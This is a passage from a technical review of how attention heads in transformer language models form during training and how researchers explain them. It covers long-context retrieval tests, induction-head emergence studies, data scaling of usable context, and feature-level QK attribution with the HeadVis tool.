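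But this can't be the whole explanation. Oskin also presented the distant passage to Mistral as if it were only about 8,000 tokens back. The model found the code in 24 of 25 cases when given the name, but in only 1 of 25 when given the description. By the formula, 22 planes are reliable at that distance, nearly as many as the 24 at 5,000 tokens, where descriptions had worked 63% of the time. In another test, a search by content picked out the right passage every time and placed it within reach of Llama-3.1-8B, but the model never gave the right code.

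*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* reports that adjusting the rotary encoding according to the question raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on NoLiMa from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000 tokens. The improvement was larger at 4,000 tokens, from 36.7% to 56.5%, so the method does more than fix a problem with long distances.

All of this evidence comes from a small set of models. Oskin's census covers one model and counts tokens as distant if they are at least 65 positions back, while the tests with descriptions reach 128,000 tokens. The only link between them is that, in a successful needle test, attention to the distant text peaked in layer 15, which contains one of the 13 heads from the census. Oskin didn't check whether the same heads were responsible. The tests with descriptions cover Mistral and two Llama models, all with similar designs and rotary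 encoding in every layer. Models such as gpt-oss limit half of their layers to nearby text, and some Granite models have no position encoding in their full-attention layers, so these models may divide local and distant reading differently. The results also don't show whether larger or newer models can find a passage by its description at 128,000 tokens.

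## How training produces these heads

Every head starts as matrices of small random numbers, and each training step adjusts these numbers in a direction that lowers the loss. We can write down that direction for one head and one predicted token.

### How the loss on one token changes a head

Suppose a head reads at position $i$, and $\ell$ is the loss on the next token. As with contribution weights, $o_i$ is the head's output and $u_j = W_{OV}\,x_j$ is what the head would add if it put all its attention on token $j$. A small change in the output lowers the loss fastest in the direction $g = -\partial \ell/\partial o_i$, so $r_j = g \cdot u_j$ measures how useful the content of token $j$ is for this prediction. If the output goes straight to the unembedding, $r_j$ is how much $u_j$ raises the logit of the right token, minus the average amount it raises all logits, weighted by the model's current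 probabilities.

Training moves each attention score $s_{ij}$ in proportion to

$$\delta_{ij} = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_{ij}} = A_{ij}\Big(r_j - \sum_{l \le i} A_{il}\, r_l\Big)$$

A token's score therefore rises if its content is more useful than the head's current mix, and falls if it is less useful. For example, when "are" follows "The keys to the cabinet", a new head might give each of the five tokens a weight of 0.2. If $r$ is 1 for "keys" and 0 for the others, the mix has a usefulness of 0.2. The push on the score of "keys" is then 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16, and the push on each other score is 0.2 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.04. With 1,000 tokens in the context, the push on "keys" would be only about 0.001.

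The score is a dot product, so training raises it by turning the query and the key towards each other:

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial q_i} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_{j \le i} \delta_{ij}\, k_j, \qquad -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial k_j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,\delta_{ij}\, q_i$$

Training changes the query and key matrices so that the query from "cabinet" and the key from "keys" move closer together. The head uses the same matrices at every position in every text, so these changes also affect other texts. Over many examples, changes that help in one text and hurt in another cancel out, while those that reflect a regularity, such as plural nouns taking plural verbs, add up.

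The corresponding expression for the values is $-\partial \ell/\partial u_j = A_{ij}\, g$, so the OV circuit learns mostly from tokens that already get some weight. The QK circuit learns nothing if all tokens have equally useful content. Each circuit therefore improves faster once the other has begun to work.

### Why an induction head gains little at first

An induction head also depends on a previous-token head. To predict "Hart" after a second "Alex", it needs the mark "after Alex" that the previous-token head leaves at the earlier "Hart". Without that mark, training can raise the score of "Hart" only by linking "Alex" directly to "Hart". This helps in a text about Alex Hart but not in texts where Alex has another surname, so such changes mostly cancel out across texts.

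Conversely, the loss at the second "Alex" can affect the previous-token head only through the induction head's key for "Hart". If that key doesn't depend on the previous-token head's mark, the gradient from this loss is zero. A previous-token head can still form without that gradient, because the last two tokens predict the next one better than the last token alone.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, illustrate this dependence with a toy model in which three quantities must multiply to the right result. In its simplest form, the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$, and training changes $a$ at the rate

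$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

If $a$, $b$ and $c$ all start at 0.01, the product takes about 95 units of time to reach 0.01, then fewer than 4 more to reach 0.5. If $b$ and $c$ are instead fixed at 1, $a$ reaches 0.5 in 0.7 units. A long plateau followed by a sudden improvement can therefore occur without a sudden change in the data or the training procedure.

### The abrupt change early in training

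Olsson and colleagues first reported such a change in language models. They analyzed snapshots of 34 transformers taken during training. The small models had one to six layers, with or without MLP blocks, and the full-scale models had 13 million to 13 billion parameters. To measure how much a model gains from context, they compared its loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th, and called the difference the in-context learning score.

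The difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the right token is about 1.5 times as probable at position 500 as at position 50, on geometric average. Prefix-matching scores, which measure how strongly heads attend to the token after an earlier match, jumped in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads, showed none of these changes.

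The predictions that changed were the ones induction heads would affect. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the model got much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" until then.

The timing alone doesn't show that induction heads caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that a head could match on the previous token without help from another head. In this "smeared key" design, each head mixes the key of a token with the key of the token before it, in a proportion $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that it learns:

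$$k_j \;\leftarrow\; \lambda\, k_j + (1 - \lambda)\, k_{j-1}$$

The key at "Hart" can now contain "Alex". With this change, one-layer models also developed the large gain from context, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before. This is good evidence that the models had lacked a way to match on the previous token.

In the most direct test, Olsson and colleagues switched off heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times in total across models and snapshots. In small models without MLP blocks, induction heads accounted for nearly all of the in-context learning score from the start of the abrupt change to the end of training. For most other heads, switching one off raised the score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this happens because damaging ordinary prediction leaves more tokens that the context can help predict.

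They did not run ablations on the full-scale models. They rated their best evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small models without MLP blocks | Small models with MLP blocks | Full-scale models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, from correlation and known mechanism |
| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

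For the full-scale models, the main evidence is that induction heads and the in-context learning score rose together. Each of these models had only 14 or 15 snapshots, so the shape of the rise is uncertain. Olsson and colleagues consider the most compelling alternative explanation to be that other pairs of cooperating heads might form in the same period. They also point out that the mechanism could change later in training while the score stays constant.

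In the 13-billion-parameter model, some heads that met the test for induction on random tokens also handled patterns that weren't exact repeats. One helped translate between English, French and German by attending to the word that came next in the other language. Such examples make a larger role for induction heads plausible but don't show how large it is.

The score is also a narrow measure. It was about 0.4 for both a two-layer model and the largest model, because the larger models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. It doesn't measure how well a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, which is what many people mean by in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt have found that a different set of heads is responsible for that ability.

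### Which parts must form, and in what order

To find out which parts cause the delay, Singh and colleagues trained two-layer models without MLP blocks on a small artificial task. Each sequence contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a random label, and then repeated one of the characters, whose label the model had to give. The model first learned to guess between the two labels, which was right half the time. After a long plateau, its accuracy quickly rose to 99.99%.

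They then repeated the training with some of the model's internal values fixed at what a finished circuit would produce, which they call clamping. With perfect attention to the previous token from the start, the plateau and the sudden drop in loss remained much the same. When Singh and colleagues also supplied what the first layer copies, the drop took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. The loss fell smoothly, with no plateau, only when the model had a single part left to learn. They identified three such parts:

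- attending to the previous token and copying it forward,
- matching the query to that copy,
- copying the label to the output.

The second part, matching, was learned more slowly when the data had more kinds of characters, and the third, copying, when it had more labels. Singh and colleagues suggest that a large vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason. They also found that one head in the second layer was enough to learn the task, but training was faster with eight.

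Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out an order for these parts mathematically. They simplified the model until three numbers described the whole circuit, and proved that the numbers grow large in a fixed sequence when they all start at zero:

1. The output forms first. Even with equal attention to everything, the second layer returns an average of all the labels, which includes the right one, so copying it to the output already lowers the loss a little.
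2. The matching forms next. An untrained first layer also averages everything before it, so each label already carries a faint trace of the item it belongs to, and the second layer can begin to match on that trace.
3. Attention to the previous token forms last, when a sharper trace has become very useful.

An induction head can therefore begin to form before a proper previous-token head exists, but only from a weak signal. With $N$ pairs in the context, the first step takes time proportional to $N$ and the whole process takes time proportional to $N^2$. The proof assumes that all items and labels are orthogonal and that the model answers only one question per sequence, always about the last pair. The order might differ in a language model, where previous-token heads also have other uses.

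Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, tested the dependence in a 12-layer model with 127 million parameters. They trained a donor model on 100 million words of English and copied parts of it into a randomly initialized model with new embeddings and a new tokenizer. They then trained this model on 30 million more words and measured how much of the donor's perplexity advantage it kept.

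| Parts copied from the donor | Share of the advantage |
|---|---|
| First layer only | 14% |
| First layer and four induction heads | 39% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% |
| First layer and two previous-token heads | 64% |
| First layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 79% |

Without the previous-token heads, the induction heads helped hardly more than random ones. The first layer matters because its MLP block writes a constant vector that the previous-token heads need to attend by position. Fittschen and colleagues also built a circuit by hand in a random model, using measurements from the donor but none of its weights. This model reached a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for one that started from the full donor and 88.4 for one that started from random weights. The advantage therefore came from the circuit, not from any knowledge of English in the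 copied weights. Most of the advantage disappeared once the model that started from random weights had formed its own induction heads, after about 15 to 30 million words.

Training doesn't consistently turn the same heads into induction heads. Fittschen and colleagues trained the same randomly initialised model three times, with different embeddings, tokenizers and data order. Induction heads formed at 12 different positions in the network across the three runs, and no two runs shared a position.

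A model can change abruptly several times while learning a task that requires more than copying. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, trained small models on item–label pairs whose labels depended on which of three tasks was in use, so the model had to infer the task. Accuracy stayed at 30–40% while the model ignored the context, rose to about 75% when it began to use only the labels in the context, and reached 100% when it connected each label to its item. In models with several heads, accuracy rose more smoothly although the attention patterns still changed abruptly, so a smooth accuracy curve does not rule out sudden changes in the heads.

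### Which texts favour induction heads

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) asked how early induction heads appear on ordinary text. They varied the number of sequences per training step, $B$, and the length of each sequence in tokens, $C$. The number of training tokens before induction heads begin to form was close to

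$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 steps. With 512 sequences, it gives about 410 million tokens but only 780 steps. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

The formula doesn't fit every training run. Olsson and colleagues trained their models on about a million tokens per step. If each sequence was 8,192 tokens long, the formula gives about 0.4 billion tokens, well before the window that began at 2.5 billion. Their learning rate was still increasing for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may explain part of the gap. Aoyama and colleagues also count from the first sign of a rise.

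In ordinary text, induction heads formed in fewer training steps when sequences were longer, but they took more training tokens to form. The drop in steps seems to contradict the result that training time grows with $N^2$. But in the simplified task of Muşat and colleagues, a longer context only adds distracting pairs to a single question, while in ordinary text it also adds repetition and more tokens to predict.

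Aoyama and colleagues also changed how many sequences contained a repeated pair of tokens, while keeping $B$ and $C$ the same. More repetition made the induction heads stronger but did not make them form earlier. The heads never formed with sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, which contain little repetition. In artificial data, whether they formed depended mainly on how often pairs recurred and how reliably the first token predicted the second.

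Similarly, Fittschen and colleagues found that models formed induction heads on English text and on sequences of its part-of-speech tags, such as "noun" and "verb", but not on Shuffle-Dyck. Shuffle-Dyck is an artificial language of matching brackets in which pairs of different types can cross.

No particular batch of text seems to trigger the abrupt change. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimated which training samples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training. Highly influential samples from earlier or later in training also worked in the critical window, and the heads kept developing even when 95% of the samples in that window were masked. This fits the toy model above, in which steady pressure produces a sudden change.

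### How attention over distance changes during training

Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, measured how far attention reached as they trained GPT-2 models from scratch. At each checkpoint, they gave the model 500 common tokens in random order, then the same 500 again. For each head, they averaged the attention scores from a token in the second half to the tokens at each offset from its earlier occurrence. An induction head should attend to the token at offset +1.

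Two patterns emerged in GPT-2 small over 4,000 training steps on Wikipedia text. The first was a preference for recent tokens, which Mistry and colleagues measured as the slope of a line through the scores at offsets of more than 50 tokens. They included only heads whose score peaked at +1 among nearby offsets. The slope was 0 before training, 0.0015 after 1,000 steps and about 0.003 after 3,000, when it levelled off. Multiplying the learned position vectors by a larger factor strengthened the preference.

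The second pattern peaked at +1 and fell off quickly at larger offsets. By the end of training, the scores dropped by a factor of $e$ about every three tokens. So these heads could find a match hundreds of tokens back, but they mostly attended to only the few tokens after it. In GPT-2 medium, the same drop took longer, about 12 tokens on average.

Mistry and colleagues say induction heads develop gradually, but their checkpoints also fit a fairly sudden start. They counted a head as an induction head if its score peaked at +1 among the 21 offsets from −10 to +10. About 7 of the model's 144 heads would pass by chance. The count was 4 before training, 3 after 500 steps and 19 after 1,000. On a larger set of web text, the average induction score of these heads rose from 0.0003 at step 500 to 0.03 at step 1,000, then only to 0.05 by step 10,000.

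These heads also affected the models' output. The trained models tended to continue a random list with the token that had followed the current token earlier in the list. When Mistry and colleagues switched off the strongest induction heads, about 5% of all heads, this tendency disappeared. Switching off the same number of other heads in the same layers had a much smaller effect.

### How much training text a distant link requires

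The same induction circuit can handle a match at any distance, but the model has to learn links between particular words from examples. The further apart two words are, the weaker their statistical link usually is, so the model needs more text to distinguish the link from chance. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses this relationship to predict how far back a model can usefully read.

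For two tokens $\mu$ and $\nu$ at a distance of $n$, they measure how much more often the pair occurs than it would by chance:

$$C_{\mu\nu}(n) = P(x_i = \mu,\; x_{i+n} = \nu) - P(x_i = \mu)\,P(x_{i+n} = \nu)$$

The largest singular value of this matrix gives the strength of the strongest link at that distance. In the texts they studied, it fell roughly as a power law, $n^{-\beta}$. A training set of $P$ tokens gives only an estimate of each entry, with random errors of about $1/\sqrt{P}$. Leaving out constants, a link of strength 0.001 stands out from the noise after about a million tokens. The greatest usable distance $n^*$ is where the link and the noise are equally strong:

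$$(n^*)^{-\beta} = P^{-1/2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n^* = P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

Doubling the usable distance takes $2^{2\beta}$ times as much data. With $\beta = 0.88$, that is about 3.4 times as much, and a tenfold increase in distance takes about 58 times as much.

The loss follows from this if the model quickly learns to use everything within the usable distance. The remaining loss then comes mostly from the text beyond $n^*$. Cagnetta and colleagues found that the conditional entropy, the loss of an ideal predictor that sees the last $n$ tokens, approaches its limit $H_\infty$ as $n^{-\gamma}$. Substituting $n^*$ for $n$ gives

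$$L(P) - H_\infty \;\propto\; (n^*)^{-\gamma} = P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

| | TinyStories (short AI-written stories) | WikiText (Wikipedia articles) |
|---|---|---|
| β, decline of links with distance | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| γ, decline of entropy with context | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Data needed to double the usable distance | 3.4 times as much | 3.7 times as much |
| Predicted loss exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

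An exponent of 0.185 means ten times as much data removes about 35% of the avoidable loss. To test the predictions, Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers on different amounts of each text, fitted an exponent to the measured losses and computed its 95% interval. On TinyStories, the interval overlapped the predicted range when they fitted up to 10 of the first 12 points of the curve. On WikiText, it overlapped for all 8 points.

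The prediction was not adjusted to fit these curves, but only $\beta$ comes from counting tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of trained models, so the prediction isn't entirely independent of what such models can learn. This is less of a concern because transformers and other types of model gave similar values of $\gamma$.

The main limit is that, even with the most data, the usable distance in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens. In WikiText, the decline of links with distance changed slope at about 32 tokens, and the prediction uses the slope before that point. If $\beta$ stayed at 0.88, going from 30 tokens to 3,000 would take about 3,300 times as much data, but nobody has tested this.

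The threshold also applies to links between particular pairs of tokens. An induction head learns one rule from every repeated pair, whatever the tokens are, so it can pool evidence that would be too weak for any one pair. A model may therefore learn to copy a rare name from far back in the text well before it could learn what that name usually predicts at the same distance. Cagnetta and colleagues mention a related exception in artificial data, where convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at different positions, did better than the theory allows.

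### When a model learns tokens that need a long context

The theory implies that a model should learn short-range links first. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this at a much larger scale in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Throughout training, they recorded its loss on individual tokens in a fixed set of texts. The loss on a typical token stayed on a plateau, fell within a limited period, then levelled off again. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and took the middle of the fall as the token's learning time.

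They then measured how much context the model needs to predict each token, defined as the shortest stretch of preceding text that recovers 90% of its performance with the full context. On average, the model learned tokens later if they needed more context, and this trend continued steadily up to the highest group, which needed more than 256 tokens. This agrees with Scheibner and colleagues' finding that their model's predictions from long contexts improved later in training than its predictions from short ones.

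Context length may not cause the delay, though. The model also learned rare tokens later than common ones, and code and reasoning later than general text. Tokens that need a long context may more often be rare or belong to harder kinds of text, but Wang and colleagues report each trend separately.

A model can learn to predict such tokens late in training even though induction heads appear early. An induction head can raise the probability of a repeated name as soon as it forms, even from hundreds of tokens back. But for many tokens that need a long context, the model must also have learned which earlier passage is relevant or what its words imply, and this can take much longer. The constant score that Olsson and colleagues observed doesn't rule out such progress, because it measures only the difference in loss between two positions and stays the same if the loss falls equally at both.

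## Why a head attends to a particular token

To predict many of the tokens that need a long context, a model has to find the relevant passage among thousands of tokens. An attention map shows which token a head attended to, and the attention score shows how well the query and key matched. Both give only one number for each pair of positions, so neither shows which properties of the two tokens produced the match. *Progress on Attention*, an informal Anthropic report by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, calls identifying those properties the core remaining problem in explaining attention.

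### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address the problem with a method called QK attribution. It relies on features, directions in the residual stream that stand for recognisable properties such as "first name". To find features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each stream vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

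$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(i)\, v_a + b + e_i$$

Here $v_a$ is the direction of feature $a$, $f_a(i)$ is how active the feature is at position $i$ (0 for most features), $b$ is a constant vector, and $e_i$ is the error, the part of the stream that the autoencoder doesn't reproduce. Researchers name a feature after what the texts that activate it have in common.

The attention score, $x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j/\sqrt{d}$, is linear in each of the two streams. Substituting the sum for both streams therefore gives one term for each pair of features:

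$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{a}\sum_{c} f_a(i)\, f_c(j)\; v_a^\top W_{QK}\, v_c \;+\; \text{terms that contain } b \text{ or } e$$

Suppose a head at "cabinet" reads "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet". The query side has two active features, "verb due next" (activation 2) and "furniture" (1). The key side has "subject of the sentence" (1.5) and "metal object" (1). The head's matrices give the first pair a strength of 0.8 and the pair "furniture" and "metal object" a strength of −0.4, and they ignore the other two pairs:

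| | Key: "subject of the sentence" | Key: "metal object" |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "verb due next" | 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 0 |
| Query: "furniture" | 0 | 1 × 1 × (−0.4) = −0.4 |

The score for "keys" is 2 if we leave out the constant and the errors. If four other tokens each score 0, "keys" gets a weight of 0.65. Without the "subject" feature, its score would be −0.4 and its weight would be 0.14. This head therefore attends to "keys" because it is the subject.

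Real scores have far more terms, since a hundred active features on each side make 10,000 pairs. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) warns that a score can depend on the balance between many of these pairs. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and examine the largest. In models with rotary encoding, the strength of each pair also depends on the distance between the tokens.

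QK attribution explains one head at one pair of positions, so researchers first need to know which heads matter for a prediction. Kamath and colleagues find them with an attribution graph, whose nodes are features and whose edges show how much one feature contributes to another. They calculate each head's share of an edge from feature $c$ at position $j$ to feature $a$ at position $i$ in the next layer:

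$$\text{loading}_h = f_a(i)\, f_c(j)\, A^h_{ij}\; v_a^\top W^h_{OV}\, v_c$$

This works because the graph has features at every layer. An edge that skipped several layers could run through too many chains of heads to calculate each one's share. The drawback is that contributions passing through MLP blocks are no longer linear, so a graph may describe only the prompt it came from.

### "Aunt Sally"

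After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". An earlier graph from the same team had shown that "Sally" features at the "Sally" token raise the logit of "Sally" at the end of the prompt. The graph held the attention weights fixed, so it couldn't show why the heads attended to "Sally" rather than another token.

In this example, part of the heads' score for "Sally" came from key features for names in general, and part from features for the names of aunts and uncles. A literal induction head would use a narrower criterion, matching "Aunt" with a mark at "Sally" showing that the previous token was "Aunt".

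To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads that carried most of the information between the two positions and reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally". They changed only the input to these heads' QK circuits, so the heads could still copy "Sally" if they attended to it. After this change, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

The features at "Sally" depend on information from "Aunt", one position earlier. The heads that carried it behaved like previous-token heads on this text, but their attention scores came mostly from "first name" features in the query and "title before a name" features in the key. Kamath and colleagues left position out of this analysis. Position must matter when a text contains several titles, because content alone doesn't show which title belongs to "Sally".

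Separate matches between query and key features can add up, as an example with a longer name showed. When the text introduces "Aunt Mary Sue" and later stops at "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". "Mary" in the query matched "token after Mary" in the key, and "name of aunt or uncle" appeared in both and matched itself. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", were weak. If the head had compared the tokens along only one direction, the score would have been a product of two sums, $(q_1+q_2)(k_1+k_2)$, and all four combinations would have appeared. The head must therefore have used at least two directions. The constant part of the query also favoured names, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is.

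The query can also determine which relation the model applies to a word. Asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), the model answers "grand" (big). When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features in the query, "grand" became much less likely, and the model began to predict "petit" or near-synonyms such as "faible". *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) similarly explains a step from "large" to "small". Features for contrast and comparison helped to activate the query, and the heads' OV circuits turned the representation of "large" into that of "small".

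### Choosing an answer and checking one

In another prompt, the model has to choose whether World War II ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The tokens of option B supply the letter "B", but the model also has to select this option over the other two. The heads that selected it responded to "correct answer" features in the key. The constant part of the query already raised the attention score for keys with these features, and query features that represent being about to answer a multiple-choice question raised it more strongly.

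Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B and adding them to the tokens of option A or C. These edits changed the model's answer, which supports the account. But the account doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features seemed to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of the war from the question, and the autoencoder's errors hid most of the connections between these tokens.

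A head's attention can also indicate whether two tokens match. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Similar features at "banana" contributed to both answers, but different heads carried them. What Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads attended from "yellow" to "banana" and turned the features there into a "plausible property" feature. Discordance heads attended from "red" to "banana" and turned much the same features into a "discordant statement" feature.

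The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the scores of concordance heads and lowered those of discordance heads, and the pair "red" and "banana" did the opposite. Kamath and colleagues then suppressed one "yellow" feature and added one "red" feature in the query at "yellow". Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling a single head's output could also change the answer.

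The same heads appeared to check sums. For 18 + 5 = 23, a query feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5 matched the "5". Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign in either case that the model first worked out the right answer and then compared it with the stated one. In such a circuit, the effect of "banana" on the answer depends mainly on which heads attend to it. A method that holds attention weights fixed, such as Oh and Schuler's decomposition, would trace the answer to "banana" but miss the comparison with the colour.

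### Competition between tokens and compensation between heads

QK attribution explains a token's attention score, but the token's attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Explaining why a head attends to one token therefore also requires explaining why no other token scores higher. The method can list the terms for every position, including negative terms, but researchers still have to pick out the important competing tokens by hand.

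Even the largest term in a score may have little effect on where the head attends. For example, a term that pairs a query feature with the constant $b$ on the key side adds about the same amount to every position's score, and the softmax cancels any amount that all positions share.

These explanations are also difficult to test because doing so can require editing the inputs to many heads. To stop the model from predicting "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to edit the input to roughly 3–10% of all heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a head in a later layer starts attending to it. When they kept the attention weights of all unedited heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many edits for the same effect.

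Heads that were already reading "Sally" in parallel still do so when the weights are fixed, so the difference must come from heads that changed their attention in response to the edit. Switching off one head can therefore understate its role in the intact model, even if no other head in that model was performing the same function.

### Finding the matching directions by comparison

QK attribution is only as good as its dictionary of features. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, find the matching directions without one. They choose a property and collect keys that match the query on it and keys that don't, keeping other properties the same on average. Then they compare the average products of queries and keys:

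$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q\,k^\top \mid \text{match}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q\,k^\top \mid \text{no match}\right]$$

Whatever the two groups share cancels out. The strongest singular vectors of $\Delta C$ are the directions in which the queries and keys encode the property. In small artificial models, the method recovered the right number of directions as long as the head had room to keep the properties separate. When it didn't, the properties overlapped and the method found the wrong number.

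Lee and colleagues applied this to heads in Llama 3.1-8B that read a list and attend to the items in a requested category, such as fruits. Each of five categories needed only one direction. Swapping the components along these directions between the keys of, say, a fruit and an animal moved much more attention from one to the other than swapping the components along five random directions. Some attention stayed on the original item, so the heads must also have used other properties.

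In a second task, the model read a description of nine objects in nine boxes and had to say which box held one of them, such as the jam. It could find the box by the object's identity or by its position in the list. Identity took up nine or ten directions, and position took up two or three. Swapping either set of directions moved part of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. Identity and position did not fully explain the attention scores.

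The results agree with the "Mary Sue" case in that a head can add up several separate matches. But researchers can use this method only for properties they already suspect, so it doesn't reveal what else a head responds to.

### What heads do outside the test prompt

All these experiments started from a chosen task, but a head that selects answers in one prompt may do something else in most other texts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for studying a head across ordinary text. The tool shows the texts where the head's attention weights are highest, the tokens it most often connects, and the feature pairs that contribute to any chosen weight. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, June 2026) announced a public version covering more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Luger and colleagues used the tool on four heads of Claude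 3.5 Haiku.

#### A head that matches rhymes

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah restates induction in terms of features. If the current token has some property X, the head attends to a position whose previous token also has X. In literal induction, X is the token's identity.

In one of the heads that Luger and colleagues studied, X was a sound. The word "gleam" at the end of a line of verse attended strongly to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not occurred before. The largest feature pair matched an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The matching was looser than in literal induction, but the OV circuit then raised the logit of a line break in the same way.

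The usual induction score misses such a match because it counts only identical tokens. Luger and colleagues also found heads that matched words across languages, words with their opposites, the first items of two lists, and "aunt" with "uncle". Induction heads in early layers mostly copied literally, and looser matching appeared in the middle layers. Heads that match loosely might help a model find a passage that shares no words with the question. But Luger and colleagues did not measure how far back these heads work, and they note that heads that often attend over long distances have been studied less.

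#### A head with three unrelated behaviours

Earlier research had found that another head helps calculate the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis showed that this head also connects the tokens within some years and long words. The model's tokenizer splits the years 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. In long words, it attends from "ability" back to "interpret", for example.

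Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they vary most, to check whether the behaviours are also separate inside the head. All three plots showed a distinct cluster for each behaviour. The three behaviours also covered most of the examples they examined. A stricter test would be to split the head into three parts and check that the parts together reproduce the original. Nobody has yet done this for this head.

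When Luger and colleagues tried every year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, although the feature pairs had suggested that the rule for years covers 1000 to 1999. The researchers don't explain the cutoff. Neither the attention maps nor the feature pairs had revealed it, because each example explains one weight and doesn't show where the rule stops applying.

#### The answer-selection head

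HeadVis gave a different result for a head from the multiple-choice experiment. None of the texts with the head's highest weights were multiple-choice questions, and its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud. In the examples that Luger and colleagues examined, the OV circuit always copied the content at the attended token. The QK circuit matched content that earlier layers had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to produce that content. This happened in multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers.

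The features differed each time, so these could have been several behaviours with a similar form. Luger and colleagues therefore looked at what the head's key matrix does to the "correct answer" feature. The matrix maps it close to features that mark relevant content in other kinds of text, although it is nearly at right angles to them in the residual stream. In the same comparison for the line-width head's years behaviour, the only nearby features were others about years.

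Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general function, to identify what the model is about to mention again. They are not fully convinced, since they have looked at only a handful of examples. "Relevant content" is also so broad that it's hard to say what would be an exception.

#### A head that attends to the city that does not belong

The fourth head mostly connects places, people and teams, but how closely they are related doesn't explain which one it attends to. From "Madrid", it attended to the footballer Messi rather than Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only non-European country in a list.

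Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities and saying they were all in one country, although one wasn't. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. By chance, this would happen about 20% of the time.

The QK circuit produces this preference by reversing a similarity. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities are slightly similar, with an average cosine of 0.17. After the head's query and key matrices are applied, the average cosine is −0.47 for the country's own cities and 0.01 for other cities. The head therefore attends to the foreign city because the country's own cities get low scores, which looking only at the foreign city's score would miss.

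This mechanism explains only part of what the head does. Some of its strongest examples aren't about places, and others connect places in the same region.

#### Why "Ivory" attended to "a"

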